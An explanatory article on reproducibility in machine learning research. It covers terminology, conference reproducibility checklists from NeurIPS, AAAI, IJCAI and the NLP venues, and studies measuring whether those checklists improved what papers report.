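# Reproducibility checklists, model cards and artifact badges in machine learning: what they document and what they leave out

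## What does it take to reproduce a machine learning experiment?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most research in the field is experimental. A team trains a model, measures its performance, and publishes the result. Another team reproduces the experiment if it independently reaches the same result or conclusion, by any method. This ought to be easier than in biology or physics because the experiments run on computers, but Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that researchers have had difficulty in a surprisingly large number of cases.

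Researchers now use three kinds of document to make machine learning work easier to check or reuse. On a reproducibility checklist, authors state question by question what their paper reports or releases. They usually complete it when they submit the paper, and the reviewers who judge the submission are the first to read it. Developers write a model card when they publish a trained model, describing its intended use, training, evaluation and limits. Its readers are mainly people deciding whether to use the model, rather than people who want to train it again. An artifact badge is a mark on a published paper. A committee awards it after examining the code, data and similar material behind the paper, usually once reviewers have accepted the paper. The badge is for the paper's readers, and at the programming conference OOPSLA it appears on the first page, according to SPLASH's *Call for Artifacts*.

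The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created to use in the study or that the experiment generated. Beyer and Winter (2025) quote this definition in a tutorial and give software tools, experiment scripts, data and documentation as examples. Machine learning artifacts also include checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, and specifications of the software environment. *ReproBridge* (2026), a proposal for packaging experiments so that others can rerun them, includes both.

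### One experiment and what it consumes

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) uses a classic exercise, comparing programs that recognise handwritten digits, to show how many steps an experiment contains. Somebody first collects digits from different writers, scans them, and makes one image per digit. A pre-processing program moves each digit's centre of mass to the middle of the image. The researchers then choose which learning algorithms to compare, often the best existing ones and a new one of their own.

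Next, the training algorithm goes through a set of labelled images and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the model's answers match the labels more closely. The team has to choose other values itself, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the number of epochs (passes through the training images). Teams usually tune these by training with several values and comparing the results on a separate validation set. Finally, the team measures each finished model's test error, the share of images it gets wrong in a test set held out of both training and tuning. The team concludes that the algorithm with the lowest test error suits the task best.

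The experiment requires code, data, settings, random seeds, software and hardware. The code covers pre-processing, the model, training and scoring. The data include the images and their exact division into training, validation and test sets. Settings are the hyperparameters and other options, and random seeds are the starting values for the random number generators that supply, for instance, a model's initial parameters. Gundersen uses "software" to mean programs the team did not write, from the operating system to the programming libraries. The hardware is often a graphics processor (GPU). This software and hardware are part of the runtime environment, which has several layers and includes everything a run depends on other than the team's own code and data.

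A paper rarely has room for every detail of an experiment. Gundersen doubts that writing could capture them all for a fairly complex experiment, and cites Tian and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the results of the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found several details missing from the first paper. Even in the digits example, swapping two pre-processing steps might change the result. Released code fills many of these gaps but not all. According to *ReproBridge*, rerunning an experiment may still require resolving incompatible software packages, working out which configuration the authors intended, repairing the program that loads the data, and finding out how the raw output became the score in the paper.

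Pineau and colleagues also list reasons why attempts to reproduce a result fail that have little to do with missing files. Authors may use the wrong statistical test, report only favourable results, or draw conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Rerunning such an experiment exactly would produce the same numbers without correcting the error.

### Rerunning, rewriting, and testing on new data

An outsider can check the digit comparison in several ways. The narrowest is re-execution, which means running the original code on the original data again. In a reimplementation, the outsider writes new code from the paper's description and runs it on the same images. The outsider can also test the claim on new data, such as digits written by other people, usually with new code as well.

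Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, treat these as three degrees of reproducibility and point out a trade-off between them. Re-execution requires the most documentation: the method, the data, the code and the software it ran on. A test on new data requires only a description of the method. But a successful re-execution shows only that one program gives one result on one dataset. If new code and new data lead to the same finding, neither the old implementation nor the old dataset can explain it, so the finding can be attributed to the method.

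Researchers disagree about the value of rerunning an experiment's original code. Gundersen writes that when other people run the same program on the same hardware, it means only "that someone else pushes a button". Drummond, whom Gundersen and Kjensmo cite, argued in 2009 that rerunning code can do no more than check for fraud. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began asking for code in 2019, some researchers objected that the code may contain mistakes, which a rerun would repeat.

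Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, argues for preserving code and data. Others can build on the work if a rerun succeeds, and if it fails, they can use the preserved material to investigate whether the problem was in the system software or the researchers' own program. The second reason seems stronger. When a reimplementation produces a different number, the error could be in the old code or the new, and it is very hard to tell which without the old code.

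Conferences do not always require a rerun. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) accepts that some code is proprietary and some is too large for reviewers to check. In *Reproducibility*, its guidance for authors and reviewers, IJCAI expects such results to be "reproducible in principle", meaning that the paper describes the algorithm well enough for someone to reimplement it.

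Standards for reproduction differ in how closely the new results must match the original. In the digit experiment, a second team's models might give every test image the same label as before, or slightly different labels that still lead to the same conclusion under the same error calculation. The team might also use another measure and still find that the same algorithm performs best. Gundersen counts all of these as reproduction because the conclusion is the same. *ReproBridge* sets the stricter target of numerically compatible measurements, allowing for variation between runs. It also separately checks how the run arrived at its numbers, since a run can produce a matching score with a substituted measurement.

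### "Reproducible" and "replicable"

Authors use "reproduce" and "replicate" in conflicting senses. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found some groups using them "in utter contradiction with each other" and others making no distinction. Plesser traces one usage to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who worked on reconstructing computational work in the early 1990s. For Claerbout, reproducing meant running the same software on the same input and getting the same results, which a clerk could check. Replicating meant writing new software from the published description. Experimental scientists, such as chemists, already called a measurement reproducible when different staff in different laboratories, using different glassware, got the same result.

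ACM's first definitions, from 2016, were close to those used in chemistry. A different team *replicated* a result if it reran the authors' artifacts and *reproduced* it if it built everything itself. In 2020, ACM swapped the two terms on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, to match usage outside computing. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines reproduction as an outside group obtaining the same result with the authors' artifacts, and replication as the group obtaining it with artifacts it made itself. *Repeatability*, the original team's ability to obtain its own result again, kept its meaning. A "Results Replicated" badge from before the change is therefore equivalent to a newer "Results Reproduced" badge.

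Gundersen does not distinguish between *reproducible* and *replicable*, and calls an experiment reproducible if independent investigators can reach the same conclusions by following the original team's shared documentation. Pineau and colleagues use a different scheme, in which *replicable* work uses new data and *robust* work uses the same data with a different analysis, such as rewritten code.

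| Usage | Others rerun the authors' code and data | Others write new code from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout | reproducing | replicating |
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproducibility | replicability |
| Pineau and colleagues | reproducible | robust |
| Gundersen | reproducible | reproducible |

It is still unclear what to call a rerun on a different machine, even after the change in vocabulary. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) places reruns of published code on other infrastructure between ACM's two terms. Running GPU benchmarks on machines without GPUs came closer to replication. Studies of commercial language models are even harder to classify, because the company may change the model before anyone repeats the study. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance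 in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) finds that such studies fit neither definition.

Pineau and colleagues assume that a change of computer makes a negligible difference. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead counts a key finding as reproducible only if it survives ordinary differences in infrastructure and implementation, which excludes a result that appears only on the authors' own machines. Gundersen and Kjensmo similarly argue that if a result depends on the hardware, the method did not cause it. They still want authors to specify hardware and software, because otherwise nobody can rule those causes out.

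### The survey of 400 papers

Under Gundersen and Kjensmo's definition, as under Gundersen's later one, reproducibility depends on what the original team wrote down and shared. In their 2018 survey, they tried to measure how much teams wrote down and shared. They took 100 papers from each of four conferences, IJCAI in 2013 and 2016 and AAAI (the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) in 2014 and 2016. They chose the papers at random, except for 50 of those from IJCAI 2013. Of the 400 papers, they analyzed the 325 that were empirical.

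For each one they recorded whether it documented 16 items, in three groups. Five items concerned the method, among them the problem, the research question and pseudocode (an informal outline of the algorithm). Four concerned the data and the results. The remaining seven, on the experiment, included the hypothesis, the setup, the code, the hardware and the software dependencies, meaning the other software that the code needs. A paper's score in each group was the share of items it documented, and the overall score was the plain average:

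score = (method + data + experiment) / 3

A paper that documented two items in every group would score (2/5 + 2/4 + 2/7) / 3, or about 0.40. The actual mean was 0.24. No paper documented every item, and 90% documented at most two of the five method items. Gundersen and Kjensmo concluded that most results reported at top conferences were irreproducible because of how they were documented. The mean did rise from 0.21 for the 2013 and 2014 papers to 0.27 for the 2016 papers, a small but statistically significant gain.

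The average does not show which items were missing, but Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same papers in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* and published counts for each item. Of the 325 empirical papers, 29 shared the method's code, 18 shared the experiment's code, 89 specified the hardware and 46 listed the software dependencies. Descriptions were much more common, with 223 papers describing the experimental setup and 177 including pseudocode. A reader could therefore often attempt to reimplement the work but could seldom attempt to rerun it. The counts differ slightly from the 2018 tallies because Coakley and colleagues judged two items afresh. They counted method code as shared if the paper mentioned a link, even if the link no longer worked, and counted dependencies only if the paper named a package and its version. The figures cover papers from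 2013 to 2016, and code sharing has since become far more common.

The researchers who conducted the survey reran no experiments. They measured documentation and inferred reproducibility from it, so their data support a narrower conclusion than the one they drew. For several items they also required an explicit statement, so a paper that made its research question obvious without stating it got no credit for that item. The weighting adds to this effect, because stating the research question raised the overall score by one fifteenth, while listing software dependencies raised it by only one twenty-first. In a separate effort in 2019, Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing the algorithms anew and succeeded with about 63% of them, which suggests that papers with imperfect documentation can still be reproduced.

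Yet Raff's figures also suggested that poor documentation was part of the problem. Pineau and colleagues report that his success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to reply, which would inflate the gap. Even so, Pineau and colleagues thought it an open question whether machine learning had a reproduction problem or a reporting problem, and the obvious remedy for a reporting problem is better documentation. Gundersen, writing in AAAI's online magazine, called it "alarming how poorly top AI research is documented". Gundersen et al. (2018) analysed how recent papers fell short, then recommended how to document AI research. In 2019, NeurIPS made a reproducibility checklist part of submitting a paper.

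## What do conference checklists ask authors to report?

Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University and Facebook's AI research laboratory, proposed the NeurIPS checklist at the 2018 conference, after several studies had found the same gaps in experimental method across recent machine learning papers. NeurIPS tested version 1.1 on accepted papers, whose final versions were due in January 2019. The organisers collected comments from those authors, made small changes, and issued version 1.2 in March. Authors had to complete the new version when they submitted a paper in May and again with the final version in October. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item and could add a comment.

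Pineau and colleagues trace the idea of using checklists to aviation and surgery. Boeing introduced pre-flight checklists in 1935 after a prototype crashed, and the World Health Organization's surgical checklist has reduced deaths and complications. One registry lists more than 400 checklists for writing up medical studies. A review of the best-known one, for randomised trials, found that it made published reports more complete. The direct model for the machine learning checklist was the one that the journal *Nature* gives to authors in the life sciences.

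A pilot uses a checklist to make sure that each step happens before take-off. *Nature*'s checklist and Pineau's record what a paper contains, and an author can complete them correctly while answering "no" to most items. Medical reporting checklists are therefore a better guide than a pilot's to what a conference could expect, and the evidence for them is of more complete reports, not sounder results.

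### The 17 items of version 1.2

Three items in version 1.2 concern models and algorithms. Authors should provide a clear description, an analysis of complexity (how much time, memory and data an algorithm needs) and a link to the source code. For theoretical claims, they should state the result, explain the assumptions and give a complete proof.

The remaining eleven items apply to figures and tables of experimental results. Four cover how the team collected the data, where others can download it, what the team excluded or preprocessed, and how it split the examples among training, validation and testing. Another covers the range of hyperparameter values considered, the method of choosing among them and the values used. Authors also say whether they describe how they ran the experiments, give the exact number of evaluation runs, define their measure of performance and their error bars, and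 report variation as well as an average.

Only two items concern the runtime environment. The source-code item is a download link "with specification of all dependencies, including external libraries". The full text of the last item on the form is "A description of the computing infrastructure used."

The form asks for "all" dependencies, which would include transitive ones. But the same item asks for a link to the code, so a team that released code without listing its packages had to give one answer for both, and a team that released no code had no separate place to record its software. No item mentions random seeds, and the form does not define "infrastructure". An author whose paper mentioned "one GPU" could answer "yes" as honestly as one who named the processor, its driver and the operating system.

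### The 2019 code policy

NeurIPS introduced a code submission policy at the same time and called it an experiment. In 2018 it had simply allowed authors to attach up to 100 megabytes of extra material, which could include code. ICML, the second-largest machine learning conference, had a firmer policy for 2019. It "highly" encouraged authors to submit code and told them the code's availability would count in its decisions.

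The NeurIPS policy covered papers that presented experiments with a new or modified algorithm. If NeurIPS accepted such a paper, its code was "expected but not enforced", with a deadline of 27 October 2019. Reviewers therefore could not count on having the code when they judged a submission.

Pineau and colleagues list the objections they heard most often: some authors work with confidential medical or financial data, some build on proprietary software, and some run experiments too large for a reviewer to repeat. The policy addressed the first two by accepting code that did not run as released if the missing part was a dataset the authors could not share, or a commercial library that did not contain the paper's own algorithm. It also accepted code that needed specialised hardware, such as a robot. Authors had to explain what they had left out and why. For confidential data, Pineau and colleagues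 also suggest repeating the experiment on a public dataset, so that outsiders can check at least part of the work.

The policy also accepted the authors' own reimplementation instead of the code that produced their results. NeurIPS wanted the equivalent of an official implementation of the paper's contribution. That is enough for readers who want to use the algorithm, but it is a serious limitation for those who want to rerun the experiment, because the released code may never have produced the published numbers.

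### A separate checklist for code

Version 2.0 of *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) treats the paper and the code as "two separate research artefacts, each with their own checklist". It has 21 items, including a new one on average runtime or estimated energy cost. Five items apply to shared code:

- a specification of dependencies
- the training code
- the evaluation code
- trained models
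- a README, the introductory file in a code repository, with a table of results and the precise command that produces them

A day later, Papers with Code, a free website that linked papers to their code, launched the same five items as its ML Code Completeness Checklist. The site had joined Facebook the previous December, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). NeurIPS added the list to its 2020 code policy and encouraged authors to supply as many of the five items as possible. The new policy kept most of the 2019 terms, including the allowance for reimplementations, and also covered papers that introduced a new dataset.

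Dependencies now had their own item, which removed the ambiguity of the earlier form. But the new wording, "Specification of dependencies", was weaker. It dropped the word "all", and a list of package names without version numbers would arguably satisfy it.

The website Papers with Code disappeared in mid-2025 (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026, *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*). NeurIPS still sends authors to the site's templates on the code-hosting service GitHub, and its 2026 checklist recommends the site's dataset pages for looking up licences.

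### The NeurIPS checklist in 2026

The current NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions and covers ethics, licences and the use of language models as well as reproducibility. NeurIPS includes it in the required paper template and rejects any paper without it before review. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two, pointing to the relevant section of the paper if the answer is "Yes". Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final version of the checklist with the paper.

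NeurIPS threatens to desk-reject papers that omit the checklist, but it tells authors that "No" is "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, for example that error bars would have taken too much computation. "N/A" can mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available, so readers have to rely on the justification to tell which.

Questions 4 to 8 deal with experiments:

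- **Question 4, reproducibility.** Authors say whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, whether or not they release code and data. This is an exception to the tolerance for "No": NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not take it well from a paper with experiments. Authors can meet the requirement in several ways, such as a full description of a new architecture, a saved copy of the model or access to a hosted one.
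- **Question 5, data and code.** "No" is acceptable here, and reviewers cannot reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. If authors do release code, their instructions should contain the "exact command and environment needed to run" it. They should also provide scripts for the baselines, the existing methods they compare theirs with, and name any experiment that the scripts leave out.
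- **Question 6, settings.** This covers data splits, hyperparameters, how the team chose them, and the type of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters). The paper itself should give enough detail to make sense of the results, while the rest can go in an appendix or with the code.
- **Question 7, statistical significance.** Authors should report error bars or something equivalent, and say which source of variation the bars capture, such as different initial parameters or a different division of the data. They should also say how they calculated the bars and whether these show the standard deviation or the standard error.
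- **Question 8, computing resources.** The question names the "type of compute workers, memory, time of execution". The guidance adds storage, whether the team used its own cluster or a cloud provider, the computation for each run, and the total. Authors should also disclose whether the project used more computation than the paper reports, for instance on failed experiments.

The 2026 form is much more specific about computing resources than version 1.2, but mostly about their amount. Suppose a team trains a model and keeps its code private. It could answer question 8 fully by reporting that each run took 30 hours on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs in its own cluster, without giving the exact GPU model, the operating system or the library versions. The guidance on the software environment comes under question 5, where this team can answer "No" and explain that the code is proprietary.

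NeurIPS does mention versions elsewhere. Under question 12, on licences, authors should state the version of any existing code, data or model they use. The code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook lists "execution environment versions" among the information authors should make accessible when they release artifacts. Question 9 asks only whether the research conforms to that code of ethics as a whole, so a reader can't tell from a "Yes" whether the software versions are available.

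The separate guidelines for code have changed less. NeurIPS asks for training code, evaluation code and a specification of dependencies, and says a submission should "ideally" be self-contained and executable. Authors whose code does not run must explain why, and specialised hardware and non-free libraries are still acceptable reasons. The guidelines no longer mention reimplementations.

### Checklists at other conferences

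Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, introduced a checklist in 2020, based on one that Jesse Dodge and colleagues had published in 2019. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) compares the forms from four conferences in 2020 and 2021, which used 19 items between them. Eleven correspond to items on Pineau's checklist. The other eight include the number of parameters in each model, the number of hyperparameter trials and, for every test result, the matching score on the validation set.

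Conferences worded their checklists differently. In 2020, EMNLP, one of the largest NLP conferences, asked authors to report expected validation performance as a function of the number of hyperparameter trials, or a similar measure. This shows how good a result a team could expect after a given amount of tuning, which helps readers see whether a method won because its authors tuned it for longer. A year later, EMNLP accepted any summary statistic, such as a mean or error bars.

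The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) *Reproducibility Checklist* repeats Pineau's two items on the computing environment, dependencies and infrastructure, almost unchanged, but recommends the code link only for the final version of a paper. Authors had to complete the natural language processing (NLP) forms but did not have to include any of the information in their papers, and the conferences did not publish the answers. The association's reviewing system later adopted a broader Responsible NLP Checklist, which adds questions on ethics.

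AAAI made its checklist compulsory in 2021. For its January 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) lets authors answer "partial" to many items and asks for more detail about software than NeurIPS or the NLP conferences do. The infrastructure item covers GPU and CPU models, memory size, the operating system, and the "names and versions of relevant software libraries and frameworks". It does not mention drivers, and authors decide which libraries are "relevant". AAAI also asks whether the paper describes how the authors set random seeds, in enough detail for others to replicate the results. Other items cover code comments that refer to the matching steps in the paper and statistical tests of any improvement.

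IJCAI offers authors and reviewers a checklist, based partly on its own lists from 2021 to 2023, but does not collect it from authors. Reviewers instead grade each paper's reproducibility as "convincing", "credible" or "irreproducible". A paper needs to describe its computing infrastructure only "in the case of run-time critical experiments", which makes sense if changing the machine affects only speed. A paper that reports only accuracy can therefore earn the top grade without naming the computer or the libraries.

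The two conferences also treat promises to release code differently. IJCAI allows a paper to be graded "convincing" if its authors say they will release their code upon acceptance. For its 2027 conference, AAAI tells reviewers not to count such a promise as evidence of reproducibility, and to assume that anything missing from the submission will stay unavailable. The reviewers' assessment of reproducibility contributes to the decision on the paper.

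Other venues range from encouraging authors to report these details to strictly requiring it, according to López-Moreno and colleagues. The machine learning conference ICLR encourages authors to include a reproducibility statement but does not require one. The computer vision conference CVPR introduced a compulsory form on computing resources in 2026. Authors must give hardware specifications and can choose to report how much computation their work took, which can help a paper win an award. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* rejects a submission without review if its reproducibility checklist is incomplete.

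### REFORMS, a checklist for scientists who use machine learning

Conference checklists are mainly for researchers who develop machine learning methods. Scientists who apply those methods to medicine or sociology can make other mistakes. In research on predicting premature births, for example, several teams enlarged a rare group of cases before they split the data into training and test sets. Information from the test cases could then reach the model during training (known as leakage) and make its predictions look better than they were.

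*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) presents a checklist for science that uses machine learning, agreed on by 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and health research. It has 32 items in eight modules: study goals, computational reproducibility, data quality, preprocessing, modelling, leakage, metrics and uncertainty, and the limits of the findings. Authors must justify, for instance, that preprocessing used only the training data. The conference forms ask how authors split their data but don't ask for this justification.

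Authors write down the section or page where each item appears, or explain why it is missing. This makes their answers easier to check than a ticked box.

The computational module of the *REFORMS checklist template* by Kapoor and colleagues has five items: the data, the code, the infrastructure, a README, and a script that reproduces every result. Authors should identify the exact version of the code and the dataset. The infrastructure item covers the processors, memory and disk space, the operating system, the programming language and its version, all packages with their versions and dependencies, and the estimated running time. The template suggests a requirements file, a text file that lists package names and versions for Python's package installer. These details matter because, according to the accompanying guidelines, infrastructure keeps changing, and even a slightly different environment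 can make a study difficult or impossible to replicate.

REFORMS is voluntary unless a journal or referee requires it, and its creators let authors and referees decide which items are relevant. The creators call the reproduction script a "high bar" because teams that use a shared computing cluster or private data may be unable to supply one.

| Checklist | Status | Software | Hardware | Running time |
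|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pineau and colleagues, version 1.2 (NeurIPS 2019) | Compulsory | All dependencies, in the same item as the code link | "Computing infrastructure", undefined | No item |
| NLP conferences, 2020–2021 | Compulsory | As in version 1.2 | As in version 1.2 | Average runtime; energy cost accepted instead at some |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Compulsory; desk rejection if missing | Exact environment, in the guidance on released code | Type of processor, memory, storage | Time and computation per run, and total computation |
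| AAAI, 2026 | Compulsory | Operating system; names and versions of relevant libraries | GPU and CPU models, memory | No item |
| IJCAI, 2026 | A guide that authors do not submit | No separate item | Infrastructure, only if running time is critical | No item |
| *REFORMS*, 2024 | Voluntary unless a journal or referee requires it | Operating system, language and all packages, with versions | CPU, GPU, memory, disk space | Estimate for generating the results |

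## Did checklists change what researchers report?

Fewer than half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2018 had code when authors submitted the final version. A year later, after NeurIPS introduced its checklist and code policy, authors reported code for 74.4% of accepted papers. Pineau and colleagues found this encouraging but did not claim that the checklist had caused it. The checklist may not explain the increase, because ICML 2019 had only a policy of encouraging code, and the share of its papers with code still reached 67% (Magnusson and colleagues quote 64%).

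About 40% of all submissions to NeurIPS 2019 came with code, and 74.4% of accepted papers had code by publication. Some of this apparent rise comes from leaving out the rejected papers, since at ICML 36% of all submissions had code, compared with 43% of those later accepted.

NeurIPS also introduced the checklist at the same time as a code policy and a reproducibility challenge, in which volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers. The 2018 conference was not a clean baseline either, because researchers with accepted papers had already filled in a trial version of the checklist. Pineau and colleagues said they had no conclusive evidence that the programme had affected the quality of the work or of the papers. Submissions rose by nearly 40%, so the new demands had not put many authors off.

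In the 2019 checklist answers, authors said they had clearly defined the measure or statistics they used for 87% of submissions. For 36%, they said error bars did not apply to their results. Theoretical work explains only part of that 36%, since theory was the main subject of only 9% of submissions. There were no comparable answers from earlier years, so nobody could tell whether practice had improved.

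### Answers from the NLP conferences

Magnusson and colleagues had more forms and an earlier sample for comparison. They obtained checklist answers from three NLP conferences, EMNLP (2020 and 2021), ACL (2021) and NAACL (2021). After removing withdrawn and desk-rejected submissions, they had 10,405 forms, on which 62.7% of the answers were "yes".

For the earlier sample, Dodge and colleagues had checked 50 randomly chosen EMNLP 2018 papers by hand for ten of the items. Eight of the ten appeared more often in accepted papers after the checklist was introduced. Authors reported more about efficiency (such as running time), validation performance, summary statistics and hyperparameters.

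This compares a strict measure with a lenient one. Dodge and colleagues counted what they found in a paper, whereas a "yes" on the form records what its authors say is there. Some of the increase could come from authors being optimistic about their own papers. However, the 2018 sample contained only papers with experiments, which have more to report, so it may overstate how good reporting was before and make the increase look smaller than it was. The sample also had only 50 papers, so a share near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

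Little changed after the initial rise. Once Magnusson and colleagues set aside differences that probably came from changes to the form, no item's share of "yes" answers differed by more than 6.6 points between any two conferences. They describe this as stagnation, although the data span only about a year. Rewording a question could affect the answers far more than the passage of time did. When EMNLP relaxed its item on expected validation performance in 2021, the share of "yes" answers changed by 27.3 points.

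Code sharing did not increase either. Authors reported a link to code for only 45.9% of submissions. Reviewers rated those papers 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a five-point scale, than papers whose authors answered "no", but the conferences accepted the two groups at nearly the same rate. Authors who did not share code often left out other information too. 29.8% of their papers reported every item on computing efficiency, and 21.2% reported none.

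Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of "yes" answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53). Grouping hides most of the variation between individual papers, though, and papers with a "yes" on a given item had an acceptance rate that was, on average, only 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate.

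The link probably doesn't mean that completing the form improved a paper's chances. A team with the time and hardware for repeated runs and a thorough hyperparameter search has more to report, and probably a stronger paper. The 664 submissions with "yes" for every item are also evidence against a direct effect, since their acceptance rate was 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below average at each of the four conferences. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked "yes" without considering each item, and think reviewers judged the paper itself. At NeurIPS 2019, answering "not applicable" to some of the items about experiments was associated with a higher acceptance rate.

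EMNLP published the completed forms of the newer Responsible NLP Checklist for its 2025 papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 of them. In the main track, 57.8% of answers were "yes", but this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 62.7% because the questions differ. Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about reproducibility than to those about ethics and social impact. When they had to explain a "no", nearly half wrote nothing or at most ten words.

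### Reading 56,800 papers for seven items

Coakley and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the text of 56,800 papers instead of relying on authors' answers. The papers came from the main programmes of AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. About 92% were empirical, and the analysis covers seven items in those papers. For each item, the model gave a yes-or-no answer and quoted the passage that supported it.

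The requirements are modest. The rules for code and software dependencies are the same as in the recount of the 2013–2016 papers, so a paper with a dead link to its code still counts as having open code. A paper that uses a well-known public dataset counts as having open data.

Coakley and colleagues used the 400 papers from Gundersen and Kjensmo's earlier survey to refine their instructions to the model. They then labelled 160 papers from the full collection by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The counts below are calculated from their published error rates.

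| Item | Papers credited by people | Papers credited by the model | Disagreements, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 70 | 79 | 9 |
| Open code | 74 | 81 | 11 |
| Open datasets | 119 | 124 | 9 |
| Dataset splits | 55 | 53 | 20 |
| Hardware | 55 | 57 | 4 |
| Software dependencies | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| Experimental setup | 101 | 131 | 32 |

The model was most reliable on hardware and least reliable on the experimental setup, where it counted 30 papers too many. On software, 5 of the 18 papers it counted did not qualify. It overcounted on six of the seven items, so the published percentages are probably somewhat high. The trends would still hold if the model overcounted at about the same rate every year.

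The model read only the text of the paper, not code repositories, so a team that listed every package version in a requirements file but not in the paper got no credit for software. As more teams share code, the software figures probably understate what a reader can find.

Documentation improved over the decade. The share of papers with both a code link and open data rose from 11% to 64%, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. Papers with a code link, with or without open data, went from 13% to 69% of the total. The share documenting at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%, though only 1.7% of papers had all seven in 2024. Coakley and colleagues also used success rates from a replication study of 22 papers to estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%.

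Much of this change began before any of the five conferences had a checklist. Papers with both code and open data overtook papers with neither around 2017, two years before NeurIPS made its checklist compulsory.

### Trends before and after each checklist

To look for an effect of the checklists, Coakley and colleagues took the percentage of a conference's papers that documented an item each year. They fitted one straight line to the years before the conference introduced its checklist and another to the years from then on. Each line's slope is the average yearly change in percentage points. If the checklist made reporting increase faster, the second slope should be higher.

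Seven items at five conferences gave 35 pairs of slopes, and the later slope was higher in 15 of them. If checklists made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the later slope would be higher in 15 or more pairs 84% of the time (p = 0.84). The count therefore provides no evidence that checklists accelerated reporting.

The table gives the number of slopes that rose at each conference, with the slopes for the two items that concern the runtime environment.

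| Conference | Years with a checklist | Slopes that rose | Hardware, before and after | Software dependencies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 2021–2024 | 1 of 7 | 1.05, 1.92 | −0.78, −0.86 |
| ICLR | 2022–2024 (optional statement) | 3 of 7 | 1.62, 2.17 (not requested) | −0.07, 0.68 (not requested) |
| ICML | 2023–2024 | 2 of 7 | 1.56, 7.35 | 0.37, −0.25 (not requested) |
| IJCAI | 2021–2024 | 4 of 7 | −0.34, 1.23 | −1.30, 0.73 |
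| NeurIPS | 2019–2024 | 5 of 7 | 0.81, 11.74 | 0, 1.64 |

The conferences' forms covered different items, so items on a form can be compared with items left off. Coakley and colleagues list which of the seven items each conference asked for, 26 conference-item pairs in all. The slope rose in 12 of those 26 pairs (46%) and in 3 of the other 9 (33%), but these numbers are too small to mean much.

### How much the null result proves

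The test could miss a real effect, so a p-value of 0.84 does not show that checklists had no effect. With 35 pairs, the slope must rise in at least 23 to reach the usual 5% threshold. If checklists raised the slope in 60% of pairs, only about three in ten such studies would detect it. Even that figure assumes the pairs are independent. They are not, because the same papers supply all seven items at a conference and many of the same researchers submit to several conferences.

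Counting rises also ignores their size. The share of ICLR papers with open data went from falling by 0.38 points a year to falling by 0.01, which counts as one rise. The change in the slope for hardware at NeurIPS, from 0.81 to 11.74, also counts as one. At AAAI, a drop in the slope for code from 4.47 to 4.42 counts as a failure. Taking size into account does not show a general benefit from checklists either. Averaged over all 35 pairs, the slope fell by about 0.6 points a year. It rose by 2.6 at NeurIPS and fell at each of the other four conferences.

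A more serious problem is that comparing slopes misses a sudden jump. Suppose 40% of papers named their hardware every year before a checklist and 70% did so every year after it. Both trend lines would be flat, so the test would show no improvement. A compulsory form could plausibly cause such a jump, because every author first sees it in the same year. A jump would also fit the pattern in NLP, where reporting seems to have risen once and then levelled off. Measuring the change in level as well as the change in slope would be a fairer test of the checklists' effect.

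Some of the trend lines are based on very little data. ICML had its checklist for only two of the years in the study, so its later slope is the difference between 2023 and 2024. The early ICLR percentages are noisy because the conference published only 38 papers in 2014 and 31 in 2015, so a single paper changes them by about three points.

Some items also had little room left to improve. Open data reached 91% across the five conferences in 2024 and could not keep rising at the 3.48 points a year recorded before 2019, so slower growth there does not count against the checklists. But lack of room does not explain the decline at IJCAI. The share of its papers that described how they split their data had been rising by 3.91 points a year, then fell by 2.24 points a year after the conference introduced a checklist that asked for this information.

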